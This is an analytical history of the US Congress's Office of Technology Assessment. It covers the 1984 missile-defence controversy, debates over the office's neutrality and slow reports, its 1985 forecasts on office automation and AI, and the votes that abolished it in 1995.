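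Carter concluded that the prospect of a "perfect or near-perfect" defence was so remote that it should not be the basis of public expectation or national policy. Gibbons read large parts of Carter's paper aloud to the Foreign Relations Committee on 25 April. Pressler told the press it showed there was little or no hope of beam weapons eliminating the nuclear threat. Others, including the former congressman John Anderson, cited it in arguments against missile defence, and many took it for the office's official verdict.

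On 4 June the Deputy Secretary of Defense, William Taft, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper. The Defense Department said it contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons asked three outsiders to read both the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms:

- Charles Townes, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley;
- Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force lieutenant general;
- William Perry, a former under secretary of defense.

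All three praised the paper and advised Gibbons not to withdraw it. He refused the Pentagon's request and reported the reviewers' advice to the board in July.

Warner calls all three reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence, but he gives evidence only for Townes, who had publicly opposed SDI. The other two were a retired general and a former Pentagon official, neither of them obviously hostile to the armed forces. The bigger weakness was how Gibbons ran the review. He chose the reviewers himself, although his own judgement was in question, and took their advice in telephone interviews. A written review by people the Pentagon had helped choose would have been harder to dismiss.

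Some senators also accused the office of publishing secrets. Carter and Peter Sharfman, who ran the office's international security program, held high security clearances, and Carter had visited the Livermore weapons laboratory for briefings on an X-ray laser. Before publication they showed a draft to an Army official, who told them it contained sensitive material belonging to other agencies. They did not ask those agencies to formally clear the draft. Senator James McClure, an Idaho Republican, asked the FBI to investigate, and Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to do the same.

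The FBI did not open a case. It told Hatch that it would need a request from the board or one of the agencies concerned, and that publication at the request of senators made the question moot. Kunkle writes that the charges "did not hold up". That seems right about the accusation of disclosing secrets, which nobody established, but the clearance process was plainly slack. Warner criticizes the office but also blames the executive branch's procedures. The office and the Pentagon then began drafting a standard procedure for clearing future reports.

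The board had meanwhile ordered a full assessment of missile defence, which the office published in 1985. According to The New Atlantis, the assessment was more thorough, more balanced and less definite than Carter's paper, but it still offered little hope to supporters of SDI. A third report came out in 1988, with a classified version of about 900 pages. According to the report, a defence could destroy no more than "a modest fraction" of Soviet missiles. This estimate caused another uproar and helped Democrats in Congress who wanted to scale the program back.

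Kunkle says the office largely avoided contentious issues after 1984. The 1988 report makes this hard to accept, at least for missile defence. The office had returned to its normal procedures and kept publishing conclusions that the administration disliked.

### The case against the office

Warner was the most careful critic, and his case is better than its reputation as a partisan attack suggests. He did not want to abolish the office. He wrote that it performed an important function and that its quality controls, as a whole, seemed as good as those of the GAO and the Congressional Budget Office. He complained that it had bypassed those controls on a subject where it most needed them. It had hired an author with ties to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigned against SDI, and let him work without a panel. Its director had then presented the result to a Senate committee.

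The office's advisory council agreed with part of this. According to Warner, the council told Gibbons it was dissatisfied with the paper and urged him not to publish anything similarly flawed. One member said the office should have known how controversial the subject was and taken precautions.

Warner's technical case is much thinner. He cites critiques from the Pentagon's SDI office, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the physicist Robert Jastrow with two colleagues, but he does not describe a single error they found. Sharfman told Reppert in 1988 that the paper's main findings had become conventional wisdom and that even the SDI organisation would accept them, but he had managed the work and was bound to defend it. Later events still favoured Carter. SDI ended in 1993 without putting a beam weapon in space, though the end of the Cold War contributed to that as well as the physics.

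Warner also objected to the people chosen for the 1985 assessment. Carter was on the advisory panel, and Warner counted about four critics of missile defence for every supporter. The project's manager had recently written a book concluding that space lasers would not protect Americans from nuclear war. This looks bad, but the ratio alone does not show whether the panel was biased. If most qualified physicists doubted that the system would work, an evenly divided panel would have misrepresented them. If the staff had invited people because they agreed with them, Warner was right. A workshop on space weapons in January 1984 looks worse for the office. By Warner's count, only one participant clearly supported missile defence, and the chairman, McGeorge Bundy, had called Reagan's speech one of the most irresponsible of the nuclear age.

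Some of Warner's proposed reforms were sensible. He wanted the board to approve every publication and the office to print the comments of any executive agency whose information it had used, as the GAO did. Other proposals would have done damage. Letting panels veto reports would have allowed any well-organised interest to block a finding, and letting legislators nominate panel members would have brought back some of the patronage that Peterson had ended.

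The Congressional Research Service quotes Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican senator from North Carolina, as saying in 1988 that the office had been "obsessed" with proving the Strategic Defense Initiative wrongheaded and dangerous almost since Reagan announced it, and had long ago lost any claim to be objective. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman who tried for years to revive the office, defended it in 2016, saying its staff had reported that the technology would not work as claimed because they could see that it wouldn't.

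Holt's reply answers Helms's charge better than it answers Warner's. If the findings were right, repeating them in three publications was no sign of obsession. But an unfair process can still produce an accurate finding, and the next finding from that process might not be accurate.

Other critics thought the office's work was biased in general. In *Fat City* (1980), the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that its reports concentrated on Kennedy's interests and always agreed with his views. An article on the history website Bunk replies that Lambro was arguably partisan himself, and cites a 1977 GAO review in the office's defence. Neither the review nor Lambro's book is much evidence about the later reforms, since the review predates them and the book appeared only a year after Gibbons arrived.

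Former employees' testimony is more troubling because they had no reason to discredit their own work. One wrote that the reports generally favoured federal action over markets and the states. Another told The New Atlantis that when analysts disliked an idea, they would find every valid technical reason it would be hard to do, and no evidence that it could or should be done. This is a believable account of how bias gets past a panel, because each objection in the report is true even though the staff looked only for objections.

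On the other side, Morgan quoted praise from two conservative newspapers, the Washington Times and the San Diego Union. The Washington Times called the office a "voice of authority" in 1995. Neither the former employees' views nor the editorials are a systematic test, which would require comparing a large sample of reports with what later happened and checking whether the mistakes favoured one party.

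### Sclove's objection

In a report for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, Richard Sclove criticised the office for helping to create a misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective, rather than for favouring Democrats. Someone has to decide what a study covers, which effects matter and what counts as success, and those decisions involve values even if every fact in the study is correct.

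The polygraph study, for example, carefully answered a narrow question about the test's validity. A reader who cared mainly about an employee's right to refuse the test would not have found that question answered.

Carter's paper raises the same issue. He judged beam weapons by whether they could provide a perfect or near-perfect defence, which was a fair test of what the president had seemed to promise the public. But a supporter of SDI could reply that a defence stopping half the missiles might still deter an attack, because the attacker could not be sure of the result. The choice between these standards is not a matter of physics, and much of the political force of Carter's conclusion came from his using the first.

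Two Democratic congressmen have defended the office's objectivity without addressing Sclove's point. Mark Takano praised its "unbiased" assessments, and Sean Casten said it gave Congress an objective set of truths, so that members did not start by arguing about the laws of thermodynamics. Casten is right that some questions have answers that do not depend on anyone's politics, but Sclove's point is about which questions people ask.

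A better reply to Sclove is that the office's methods dealt with part of the problem. Panel members with opposing views could object to how staff had framed a study while there was still time to change it, and the list of options showed readers that the facts alone did not settle which policy to choose. But the panel met only after a committee had written the request and the board had approved the proposal. Politicians made those early choices, and arguably they were the right people to do so in a democracy. Sclove's criticism therefore counts more against the office's claim to be objective than against the claim that it was fair.

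### Three kinds of neutrality

Fair procedure, unslanted findings and both parties' belief that the office was neutral did not always go together. In 1977 the procedure was bad and most people could see that, though the quarrel was hardly about findings. In 1984 the office broke with its usual practice and reached a conclusion that has held up well. By 1988 it had gone back to full assessments, but Helms was angrier than ever.

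The office seems to have mostly deserved its reputation for fair procedure in the full assessments it published after 1978. The findings are harder to judge, because the best evidence of a general slant is a few remarks by former employees, and the best evidence against it is praise from readers. It seems more likely that the office mildly favored government action, mostly in its choice of what to examine, than that it was perfectly balanced or ran the campaign that Helms described.

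The office had the least control over what Republicans believed. Better procedures in 1984 would have removed most of the grounds for Warner's criticism, but they would not have made Reagan's supporters welcome a report that the president's favourite defence program could not do what he hoped. General Daniel Graham, a leading advocate of missile defence, resigned from an advisory committee during the full study and accused Gibbons of leaking to the press to advance a personal view.

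Ted Stevens, the Alaska Republican who alternated between chairman and vice chairman of the board, had a mixed view of the office. In March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out, he warned that by taking up such partisan subjects Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office. In 1988 he told Reppert that it had wasted a lot of time as a focal point for dissidents and had strayed into social policy, but he also said it did a good job when it kept to technology.

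## Did its reports help Congress, or did they come too late?

Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, complained that the office's big studies took so long that they came out after Congress had written the laws they might have influenced. Leary (1995) reports in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* that a full study normally took 18 months to two years. A Congress lasts two years, and bills it has not passed by then die. A chairman who requested a study in the first month of a Congress might therefore receive it too late to use it for a bill in that Congress.

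Walker repeated the point in 2001, in a statement that the Congressional Research Service quotes. He said late reports might have some intellectual value but did not help Congress do its job. The office's supporters mostly accepted that it was slow. Roger Herdman, its last director, admitted that reports sometimes lagged behind legislation, and according to one assessment of the office, slowness was probably the most frequent criticism from both supporters and detractors.

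It is harder to say how often reports came too late for a decision, because neither Walker nor the Congressional Research Service gives a count. In the office's early years, some critics had instead complained that it produced too many short analyses.

### Where the time went

At almost every stage of a study, the staff depended on people who did not work for the office.

Even deciding what a study should cover could take a while. The office brought in contractors early to help define a study, and their findings often changed its scope. When a Senate appropriations subcommittee asked in 1979 about contracts that had run over budget or past their deadlines, the office blamed most of the overruns on such changes.

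The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) lists the people who helped with the study. The 16 members of its advisory panel included managers from IBM and AT&T, an official of the AFL-CIO union federation, the head of an association of working women, and the editor of Privacy Journal. The staff also held a workshop on working conditions with 26 participants, consulted 28 people in federal agencies, and thanked about 70 outside reviewers and other contributors, though some names appear on more than one list. Just getting and answering comments from that many people would take months.

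Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown Law blamed the 18-month wait on the breadth of the studies and the rigour of this review, according to the Congressional Research Service. Fred Wood, who had directed the polygraph study, said that involving organised interests was a bedrock principle of the office's work, but that it could take a lot of time and still leave some people unsatisfied.

Two faster studies suggest that narrowing the question was a safer way for the office to save time than doing without an advisory panel. The staff finished the polygraph memorandum in nine months, with a panel, by asking only whether the test worked. Ashton Carter's 1984 paper on missile defence came out in time for a Senate hearing but had no panel, and it led to the most damaging dispute in the office's history. Two cases don't prove much, however, and a narrow question leaves out many of the indirect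 effects that technology assessment was supposed to find.

There was also some room to manage the office more efficiently. Before Herdman became director in 1993, board members warned him that money would be tighter and that reports had to come out faster. He told The New Atlantis that he responded by reorganising the programs and cutting the number of managers. In 1995 his staff expected to issue 60 to 65 reports instead of the usual 50 or so, but they were rushing to finish before the office closed and had to cut some studies short.

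### Slow problems and early answers

Julie Gorte, a former staff member, told The New Atlantis that the office tended to work on "termites in the basement" problems, not "wolf at the door" ones. Houghton similarly told the House that the really important issues do not get solved and go away in one Congress. On this view, a report on nuclear waste that came too late for one bill would still be in time for the next.

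This answer is fair for some subjects, but it doesn't fit well with how the office got its work. Most requests came from committee chairmen, who had little reason to ask about a problem until they expected to act on it. So even a slow-moving problem might reach the office only when a decision was close. Rush Holt said in 2006 that the office's reports were so timely that many were still useful, but a report can stay useful for decades even if it came too late for the vote that prompted it.

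A committee that was paying attention could have most of a study's findings months before the report was published. Herdman pointed out that researchers issued shorter interim reports when asked, or testified about studies still in progress. The office also gave briefings and wrote memoranda, and its staff remained available to answer questions after a study had ended. Other members relied mainly on summaries, and even those could be too long for them. The New Atlantis describes a representative who asked whether the one-page version could be double-spaced. A senator asked Gibbons whether the summaries would fit on an index card, and Gibbons said they would only with very fine print.

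The National Academies were often slower. According to The New Atlantis, their studies regularly took more than two years, and in some cases two years passed before the real work began. An old study of the Alaskan wilderness reportedly took twelve years, though the magazine adds that several of the academies' more recent reports had come out quickly. By contrast, a Congressional Research Service employee who had also worked at the office recalled that the service used to call anything lasting about two weeks a "major project".

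These comparisons suggest that the delay came largely from the kind of study OTA did, because the academies also relied on outside experts and were no faster. They don't rebut Walker, though, since a committee that needs an answer in June isn't helped by knowing that another body would have taken until the following year.

### Evidence that Congress used the reports

The clearest case of savings comes from a 1994 study of the Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions. The agency planned to spend more than $1 billion over five years to replace its mainframes with new computers and network equipment. The General Accounting Office had already pointed out several possible problems, and Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment for its own judgement. The office found the upgrade sound but thought the agency had not worked out how the new machines would improve its service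 to the public.

According to The New Atlantis, Congress used the office's options to save several hundred million dollars. Even $200 million would have paid for the office for about nine years at its 1995 budget. The magazine does not explain how the savings were calculated, and the auditors who first noticed the problems deserve part of the credit. The timing also helped, because the agency would be spending the money over five years and Congress could still change the plan after reading the report.

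Besides the polygraph study, The New Atlantis links reports on worker dislocation, the trucking industry, defence spending after the Cold War and preventive health care to particular bills that became law. The Supreme Court has cited several of the office's reports. Houghton said in his tribute that one study of climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. That figure is a count of bills that touched on the subject, so it doesn't establish whether the study changed any of them.

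Opinions in Congress were mixed in the 1970s. A 1977 General Accounting Office review credited the office with "significant contributions" in areas that concerned Congress, according to Bunk. The next year a House subcommittee reported that Congress was relying on the office's work. But in 1979 Jim Sasser, the Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee in charge of the office's budget, said he was passing on colleagues' complaints that the studies were mediocre and mostly gathered dust in a warehouse.

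In later surveys, most congressional staff said they found the reports useful. This is weak evidence, because staff could easily say so without having read them. The New Atlantis, which is generally sympathetic to the office, says it is impossible to know how many of the long reports anyone in Congress actually read.

Some reports were still in demand years later. In 1990, after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, the office reissued a 1975 report on tanker safety and preventing oil spills. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, members of Congress looked for two 1993 reports on weapons of mass destruction, according to a former employee of the office. Both cases support Gorte's point about problems that last. The tanker report was only a partial success, though, because its early warning was needed again fifteen years later and so had probably achieved less than it should have.

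The largest part of the office's influence may be impossible to measure. Vary Coates writes in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* that a report occasionally had a clear effect on a decision, but that more often the reports influenced the press and important constituents, who then influenced Congress. Coates had directed the office automation study, so she had reason to think well of the work, but her claim is modest. A congressman persuaded by a newspaper article might never have known that it drew on one of the office's reports.

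The office's effect on bills that failed is even harder to trace. One former staff member told The New Atlantis that inaction was sometimes a "salutary effect" of the office's work. If a report persuades a chairman to drop a bad idea before he introduces a bill, there is no vote to record it. The weakness of this argument is that any advisory body could claim credit for every foolish law Congress did not pass. But counting only new laws would be just as wrong, especially since the office's job included warning Congress about things that would not work.

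The office probably helped the committees that asked for its studies, and a few of the results were worth far more than the studies cost. There is much less evidence that other members of Congress noticed its work.

### Office automation, 1985 to 2000

The agency also had to be right about the future at least some of the time. The office automation study is a good test because its title gives an end date. A House committee and a Senate committee had asked about the effects of computers on office work, which employed about 45 million Americans. The staff looked fifteen years ahead because they thought Congress should worry more about lasting changes in the economy than about temporary difficulties.

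They expected small computers to spread, usually alongside the big central machines, and software to become more powerful and easier to use. They also expected offices to link their computers together and to record more data once, at its source, so that fewer clerks would have to retype it. All of this happened, and by 2000 a networked personal computer was ordinary office equipment. Their list of main trends left out the Internet but included growing communication between devices, organisations and places.

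These trends had already begun in 1985, so predicting that they would continue was fairly safe. The staff did better at explaining how organisations would respond. They argued that a firm first uses a new machine to do its old work, while its procedures and management still suit the old tools. Until the firm reorganises, productivity may even fall. Later it may find entirely new things to sell. American productivity growth stayed disappointing for another decade while businesses bought computers in huge numbers, then picked up in the second half of the 1990s. Economists still argue about the causes, but one of the leading explanations is slow reorganisation, which the office had described in advance, though without giving a date or a number.

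The study did less well on jobs, concluding that growth in office employment would slow and that a decline might begin in the 1990s. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, reviewed 30 years of evidence and projected that new technology would not reduce the demand for clerical workers. Timothy Hunt had been an outside reviewer of, or contributor to, the office's study, so the staff had access to the opposing view.

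Total office employment did not fall in the 1990s. Clerical work grew slowly, while managerial and professional work grew quickly. Clerical employment clearly declined only after 2000. For the period the study covered, Hunt and Hunt were closer, while OTA correctly predicted the slowdown but expected the decline too early. It had said only that a decline "may" begin, which made its forecast hard to fault but also not very useful.

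The staff also wrote chapters on clerical work at home and on sending data entry abroad, where wages were lower. Both became important. Offshore work was growing well before 2000, but only a minority of office staff worked at home until the pandemic of 2020.

### Artificial intelligence in 1985

The Office of Technology Assessment included artificial intelligence among the four case studies in another report that year, on research in information technology. AI products had only recently come on the market, including expert systems, programs that used specialists' knowledge to help people analyse problems and make decisions. The staff noted that people often exaggerated what AI could do, and that the field had already gone through several waves of optimism and disappointment.

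OTA's staff judged that existing AI was valuable in only a limited range of uses. The Defense Department wanted unmanned tanks and submarines and automated assistants for pilots, which the staff said were far beyond any system then available. The staff also asked whether expensive failures might cast doubt on the whole field.

Something very similar happened in the late 1980s. The market for expert systems and the special computers that ran them shrank, funding dried up, and people in the field began to speak of an "AI winter". A member of Congress who read the chapter in 1985 would have had good reason to be sceptical of the sales talk and the military plans.

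The chapter was a much poorer guide to the long run. The staff wrote that machines with common sense, broad knowledge of the world and the ability to learn from experience were "speculative", and that the ideas of the time were an inadequate foundation for them. That was a reasonable judgment of the ideas of 1985, but it gave Congress no way to tell when better ones might arrive. Systems that learn from enormous amounts of data now do much of what then seemed out of reach.

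Some of the chapter's questions have aged better than its description of the technology. The staff asked whether companies would draw so many researchers out of universities that basic research and teaching would suffer, and what would happen to employment if machines began to compete with human intellect.

These two reports both concern computing and are not a fair sample of the office's roughly 750 publications. Its admirers have credited it with much more. Houghton said that its studies of the Soviet bloc between 1985 and 1990 had made clear that the end of centrally planned economies was inevitable. He said this in 1995, after the collapse, and did not quote a passage. The claim cannot be checked without the original wording and its date.

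### Were Ruff and Drucker right?

The economist Larry Ruff doubted in 1970 that any committee could work out technology's effects and, according to Kunkle, did not accept that trying was harmless. The management writer Peter Drucker predicted that the office would be "a fiasco" because nobody could know the long-term effects of new technologies. *Peter Drucker and the Two Faces of Technology*, by Wartzman, quotes him as writing in 1973 that the impacts experts predict "almost never occur".

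The forecasts of 1985 support a view between the founders' confidence and this degree of pessimism. The staff were good at seeing where existing technology was heading and what it could not yet do. Carter's doubts about a near-perfect missile defence, which have held up well, also concerned the limits of a technology. Such judgements are difficult, but they do not require a theory of society.

Ruff's objection was about effects on society, and the office's record in predicting those is mixed. It got the number of office jobs partly wrong, and jobs were among the things Congress most wanted to know about. But it correctly expected businesses to have trouble turning computers into higher productivity, the kind of indirect effect Ruff thought no committee could determine. His objection is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is still a good reason to distrust a forecast that puts a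 date on a social change.

Drucker broke his own rule. Wartzman reports that in 1955 Drucker was certain automation would change jobs radically and often, and that in 1986 he warned of severe social and political strains as heavy industry shed workers. These predictions were largely right. Like the better parts of the office's work, they described a kind of change and the people it would affect, but not how many people or when.

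CIAM's *Innovation and its Impacts*, from a California management school, summarises a 1969 article by Drucker, who wanted decision-makers to understand the history and dynamics of technology instead of trying to predict its outcomes. In practice the two are hard to separate, because anyone who studies how offices adopted earlier machines will form expectations about the next one, as the office automation team did. The team also told decision-makers to start monitoring the changes at once, and warned that breakthroughs might come sooner than projected, as had happened repeatedly in the preceding few years.

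### An 18-month study of AI

The office's usual timetable would cause more trouble with AI than it did with office computers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length is measured by the hours a skilled person would need. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold during a one-year study.

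| Length of study | Doublings | Growth in task length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 months (the polygraph memorandum) | 2.5 | almost 6-fold |
| 18 months | 5 | 32-fold |
| 24 months | 6.7 | about 100-fold |

Suppose a committee had asked in March 2025 what AI could do, when the best models could manage tasks of about an hour. At METR's rate, the length of task they could manage would have passed an eight-hour working day after three doublings, or about 11 months, when the staff might still have been drafting the report. By publication in September 2026 it would have reached 32 hours. The actual results were not far off. By November 2026 public models were handling tasks of up to 27 hours, although METR was by then using a new and harder set of tasks, so the two measurements are not strictly comparable.

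A 32-fold increase in task length does not mean a 32-fold effect on the economy. METR's tasks are largely software work, and a model that succeeds half the time is not ready to replace anyone without supervision. Nobody knows how long the trend will last, but even if progress were half as fast, task length would still grow nearly sixfold during an 18-month study.

Any finding about what current models can do would therefore be out of date by the time Congress read it, and so would any estimate of what a given task costs, how much a model helps a hacker, or how far one company is ahead of another. An expert panel could review such a chapter carefully and still publish something false, because the facts would have changed since the panel last met.

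Other questions change more slowly because they depend on law and institutions. Congress would still need to decide who pays when an AI agent causes damage, what developers must tell the government about accidents, and which agency has the authority and the staff to inspect them. Power lines for data centres take years to build. The 1994 Social Security study found that an agency should know how new computers will improve its service before it buys them, and the same applies to AI.

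Employment falls in between. How many jobs are at risk depends partly on what AI models can do, which changes within months, and partly on how fast employers reorganise, which took years with office computers and may take less time now. A slow study could still be useful if it stated its findings as conditions. Whether "If AI can do a week's work without supervision, these workers will need help first" is true doesn't depend on what the models can do when the study is published, and somebody else can check every few months whether the condition has been met.

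## How was the office abolished in 1995, and why?

Congress put up with slow reports for almost twenty years before anyone seriously tried to close the office. The New Atlantis traces the change to the 1992 elections, when voters turned against incumbents and sent an unusually large and aggressive class of new Republicans to the House. In 1993 a handful of conservatives tried to end all of the office's funding, but Democrats still controlled both chambers and the attempt made little progress.

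Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 for the first time in four decades. Their House candidates had run on the Contract with America, a list of promises associated with Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, which included cuts to Congress's spending on itself. The new majority soon cut funding for committee staff and then turned to the support agencies.

### Mack's plan and the empty seats

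The plan to abolish the office began in the Senate. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the Senate's version of Congress's own budget. By March 1995 he was saying that he would end the office's funding in fiscal year 1996, which began that October. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *On the Edge* (1995) reported that congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. The office cost about $22 million, so closing it would provide about a ninth of that cut.

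Mack was the only one of the four senior appropriators who had taken a public position. But by 8 March Robert Walker was already predicting that the office would probably not survive. Congressional Quarterly, a magazine that covers Congress, had written in February that the office had "no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill".

The office's board should have been the first to defend it. Gingrich, as Speaker, had six seats on the board to fill, and it was the House's turn to supply the chairman. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the House never formally appointed anyone to the board in the new Congress, so the senators were its only members until the office closed.

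Amo Houghton and Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, nonetheless seem to have carried on as board members without a formal appointment. In June George Brown told the House that Houghton was the finest chairman the board had had in his experience, and Oxley spoke as a current member. Gingrich may have seen no point in filling seats on a board that his party expected to abolish, but the lack of appointments left the office's best Republican advocates in the House without official standing when they most needed it.

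### The House votes to keep a smaller office

Ron Packard, a California Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote Congress's own budget for 1996. His bill reached the floor on 21 June 1995 with no money for the office. Vic Fazio, the California Democrat who had chaired the subcommittee before him, proposed to restore $18.62 million, about 15 percent less than the office was getting.

Houghton offered a cheaper substitute that would abolish the office as a separate agency and move its work and about 140 of its 190 staff to the CRS, which would get an extra $15 million. He had to find the money elsewhere in the bill, and he took it from the rest of the Library of Congress, the only agency due for an increase.

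Saving the office would therefore hurt the Library, a popular institution. Packard told the House that the Library would lose 306 jobs and a quarter of its cataloguing, and that the Librarian, James Billington, had called him twice to urge a no vote. Fazio replied that Congress could repair the damage later, because the bill was $26 million below its spending limit.

The House chose Houghton's version over Fazio's by 228 to 201, but then voted 214 to 213 against putting the amended text into the bill. Part of the drop in support was probably tactical, since a member who wanted to close the office could still prefer Houghton's version, which added nothing to the bill's total, to Fazio's, which added $18.6 million.

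David Bonior, a Michigan Democrat, protested that the chairman had closed the vote while two Democrats were standing in the well of the chamber with their voting cards out (Congressional Record, 21 June 1995). The chairman denied it. AIP reported that the floor "erupted", and the Republicans then voted to adjourn for the day. The argument continued the next morning, when one Republican insisted that an event held by the party's campaign committee had nothing to do with the vote (Congressional Record, 1995).

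The two Democrats were Earl Hilliard of Alabama and Thomas Foglietta of Pennsylvania. Both supported the amendment when the House voted again on 22 June, so their votes would have carried it by 215 to 214 the day before.

Packard warned members before the second vote that the Speaker "very strongly" opposed the amendment, but it passed by 220 to 204, according to the Congressional Record (1995) for 22 June. The margin came partly from the two missing Democrats, but comparing the lists of names shows that seven Republicans who had voted no the previous afternoon now voted yes.

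This second vote resolves a conflict between two official accounts. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote in its report that the House had adopted an amendment moving the office's functions to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The CRS quotes that report in its history of the office but then states that the amendment "was not passed". The Senate committee was right about the House. The CRS statement fits only the disputed vote of 21 June, or the final law, which left out the transfer. Lee Hamilton, an Indiana Democrat who had voted for the amendment, understood the result the same way as the Senate committee. His newsletter *Congressional Reform* (Hamilton, 1995) listed the office among the agencies that the House bill would "downsize".

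### The Senate and the conference

The Senate committee rejected the transfer, arguing that the two bodies had quite different purposes, methods and governance and that a merger would "substantially harm" the CRS. The Senate's version of the bill therefore did not provide for the office to continue.

Ernest Hollings, who had helped push the office's first study through in the 1970s, tried to save the office with an amendment on the Senate floor on 20 July. The Senate killed the amendment by voting 54 to 45 to table it, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report from an association of social science organisations.

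On 27 July, House and Senate negotiators agreed to close the office. Sternberg wrote in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* that only a veto or a last-minute change of heart could save it, and he thought a veto unlikely. President Clinton vetoed the bill on 3 October, objecting that Congress was funding itself before finishing other spending bills. The office had already closed by then, and the replacement bill he signed in November did not revive it.

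The House took up the negotiators' agreement on 6 September. According to that day's Congressional Record (1995), the agreement provided $6.115 million for an "orderly shutdown", including severance pay. The Congressional Research Service puts the closing appropriation at $3.6 million. The rest was probably money left over from 1995, since Congress had previously let the office carry funds forward.

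On 28 September Houghton thanked the staff on behalf of the House, and the office closed the next day, the last working day of the fiscal year. Congress never repealed the founding law, so a later Congress could reopen the office just by funding it and appointing a board.

### The case for closing it

Packard told the House that he had served for many years on the science committee, that he knew of the office's "invaluable service" and that its staff were good professionals. He argued for abolishing it mostly because Republicans wanted to balance the federal budget, which meant taking money away from a great many people, and they thought Congress should cut its own spending first.

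The legislative budget was only about 0.12 percent of federal spending, so cutting it could barely reduce the deficit directly. Packard argued that the bill set an example. He calculated that if the whole government shrank in the same proportion, the deficit would fall by $133 billion in one year, three-fifths of the way to a balanced budget.

On this view, doing useful work did not justify keeping an agency if others could do the same work. The CRS had a science division, and the General Accounting Office had scientific staff. The House committee also suggested the National Academy of Sciences, university research programs and private institutions as alternatives. Packard wanted other bodies to take over any essential functions, and he thought Congress did not need to pay for a separate organisation to perform them.

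He also complained that some reports had arrived too late to be useful and that the office had spread into subjects "beyond science". He said it had refused to study the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that Congress abandoned after spending billions of dollars.

The argument about setting an example gave Congress a reason to cut its own budget by some amount, but it does not explain why one agency should lose everything while others lost a little or nothing. The argument is still a serious one, because it is awkward to tell hospitals and students that the country cannot afford them while protecting one's own staff. Some Democrats made it too. Hamilton wrote that Congress "must take the lead in fiscal discipline" and called the House's cuts worthwhile.

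### What happened to the other support agencies

One House subcommittee set the budgets of all four support agencies in the same bill, so how it treated the other three gives a rough test of each explanation.

| Agency | 1995 budget | House committee's plan for 1996 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Technology Assessment | about $22 million | nothing |
| Congressional Budget Office | about $23 million | no change, despite new duties |
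| Congressional Research Service | about $60 million | no change |
| General Accounting Office | $449 million | $393 million, with more cuts the next year |

Packard described the General Accounting Office's cut as 15 percent, on the way to 25 percent over two years, though these figures give about 12.5 percent for the first year. The agency lost $56 million, two and a half times the Office of Technology Assessment's entire budget. The committee was therefore willing to cut a large agency's budget deeply, but it left the agency able to function.

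Being small was evidently not enough to get an agency closed. The New Atlantis calls the Office of Technology Assessment by far the smallest of the congressional agencies, but the Congressional Budget Office cost only slightly more and lost no funding. William Clinger, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed giving the budget office another $1.1 million. Congress had just passed a law against unfunded mandates, which are costs that Washington imposes on states and cities without paying for them, and the law depended on the budget office's estimates.

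The comparison is limited because it covers only four agencies, and several explanations can fit the same pattern. The Senate vote was also close enough that a reason could have decided it by swaying five senators, even if it did not influence the other 49 who voted to table.

### Duplication and delay

The surviving agencies appeared to lack the people and money to take over the office's work, which suggests that duplication was not the main reason for abolishing it. According to Fazio, the CRS was to get an increase of only $1,000, while the General Accounting Office was losing staff. David Skaggs, a Colorado Democrat, told the House that neither budget had room to spare. Packard could reply that the agencies needed no extra money if they were already doing the same studies, but in that case they had no work to take over.

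The two chambers also gave incompatible reasons for closing the office. Packard told the House that the CRS and the General Accounting Office "can do the same thing as OTA". A month later the Senate committee refused to merge the office with the CRS because the two were so different. The Senate committee's description was more accurate, since the CRS did mostly quick work.

Some overlap did exist, as the Social Security study and Harold Brown's 1975 complaint had shown, and it might have justified a narrower office. But Packard's point about the super collider weakens his own argument, because if other agencies did the same work, one of them could have supplied the missing study.

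Walker's complaint about slowness fits the treatment of the CRS, which was fast and kept its budget, but it does not fit the rest of the bill very well. The General Accounting Office had doubled its output, from 457 investigations in 1985 to 915 in 1993, and still received the largest cut in dollars. The House committee was also proposing to rely on the National Academy of Sciences, whose studies often took longer than the OTA's.

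Walker had not always thought the office's work came too late. George Brown reminded the House that he, Walker and two other members had once signed a letter asking for a new study. In it, they credited an earlier report, *Safe Skies for Tomorrow*, with leading to the aviation safety research law of 1988. Even in March 1995, according to AIP, Walker said that the office had done "a pretty decent job" in some areas of long-term work.

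His complaint about slow reports was fair, but it was a reason to produce them faster, which Roger Herdman was already trying to do. Patrick Kennedy, a Rhode Island Democrat and Edward Kennedy's son, asked the office's opponents whether they wanted their information fast or right. This was a false choice, since a committee needs both, but closing the office would provide neither unless another body took on the work.

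### Old grievances

The New Atlantis reports that many leading Republicans and their staff thought the office was too liberal to keep paying for, though they rarely admitted it in public. Many still resented its reports on missile defence, and a few remembered the quarrel over Edward Kennedy in 1977.

If this explanation is right, Republicans would have gone after the agencies they thought had treated them badly, and the order of the cuts roughly fits. Some Republicans also resented the General Accounting Office, which came second. Doug Bereuter, a Nebraska Republican, complained that it had been unresponsive to Republicans when they were in the minority, that its work was increasingly shoddy and that it seemed more interested in headlines than in helping Congress.

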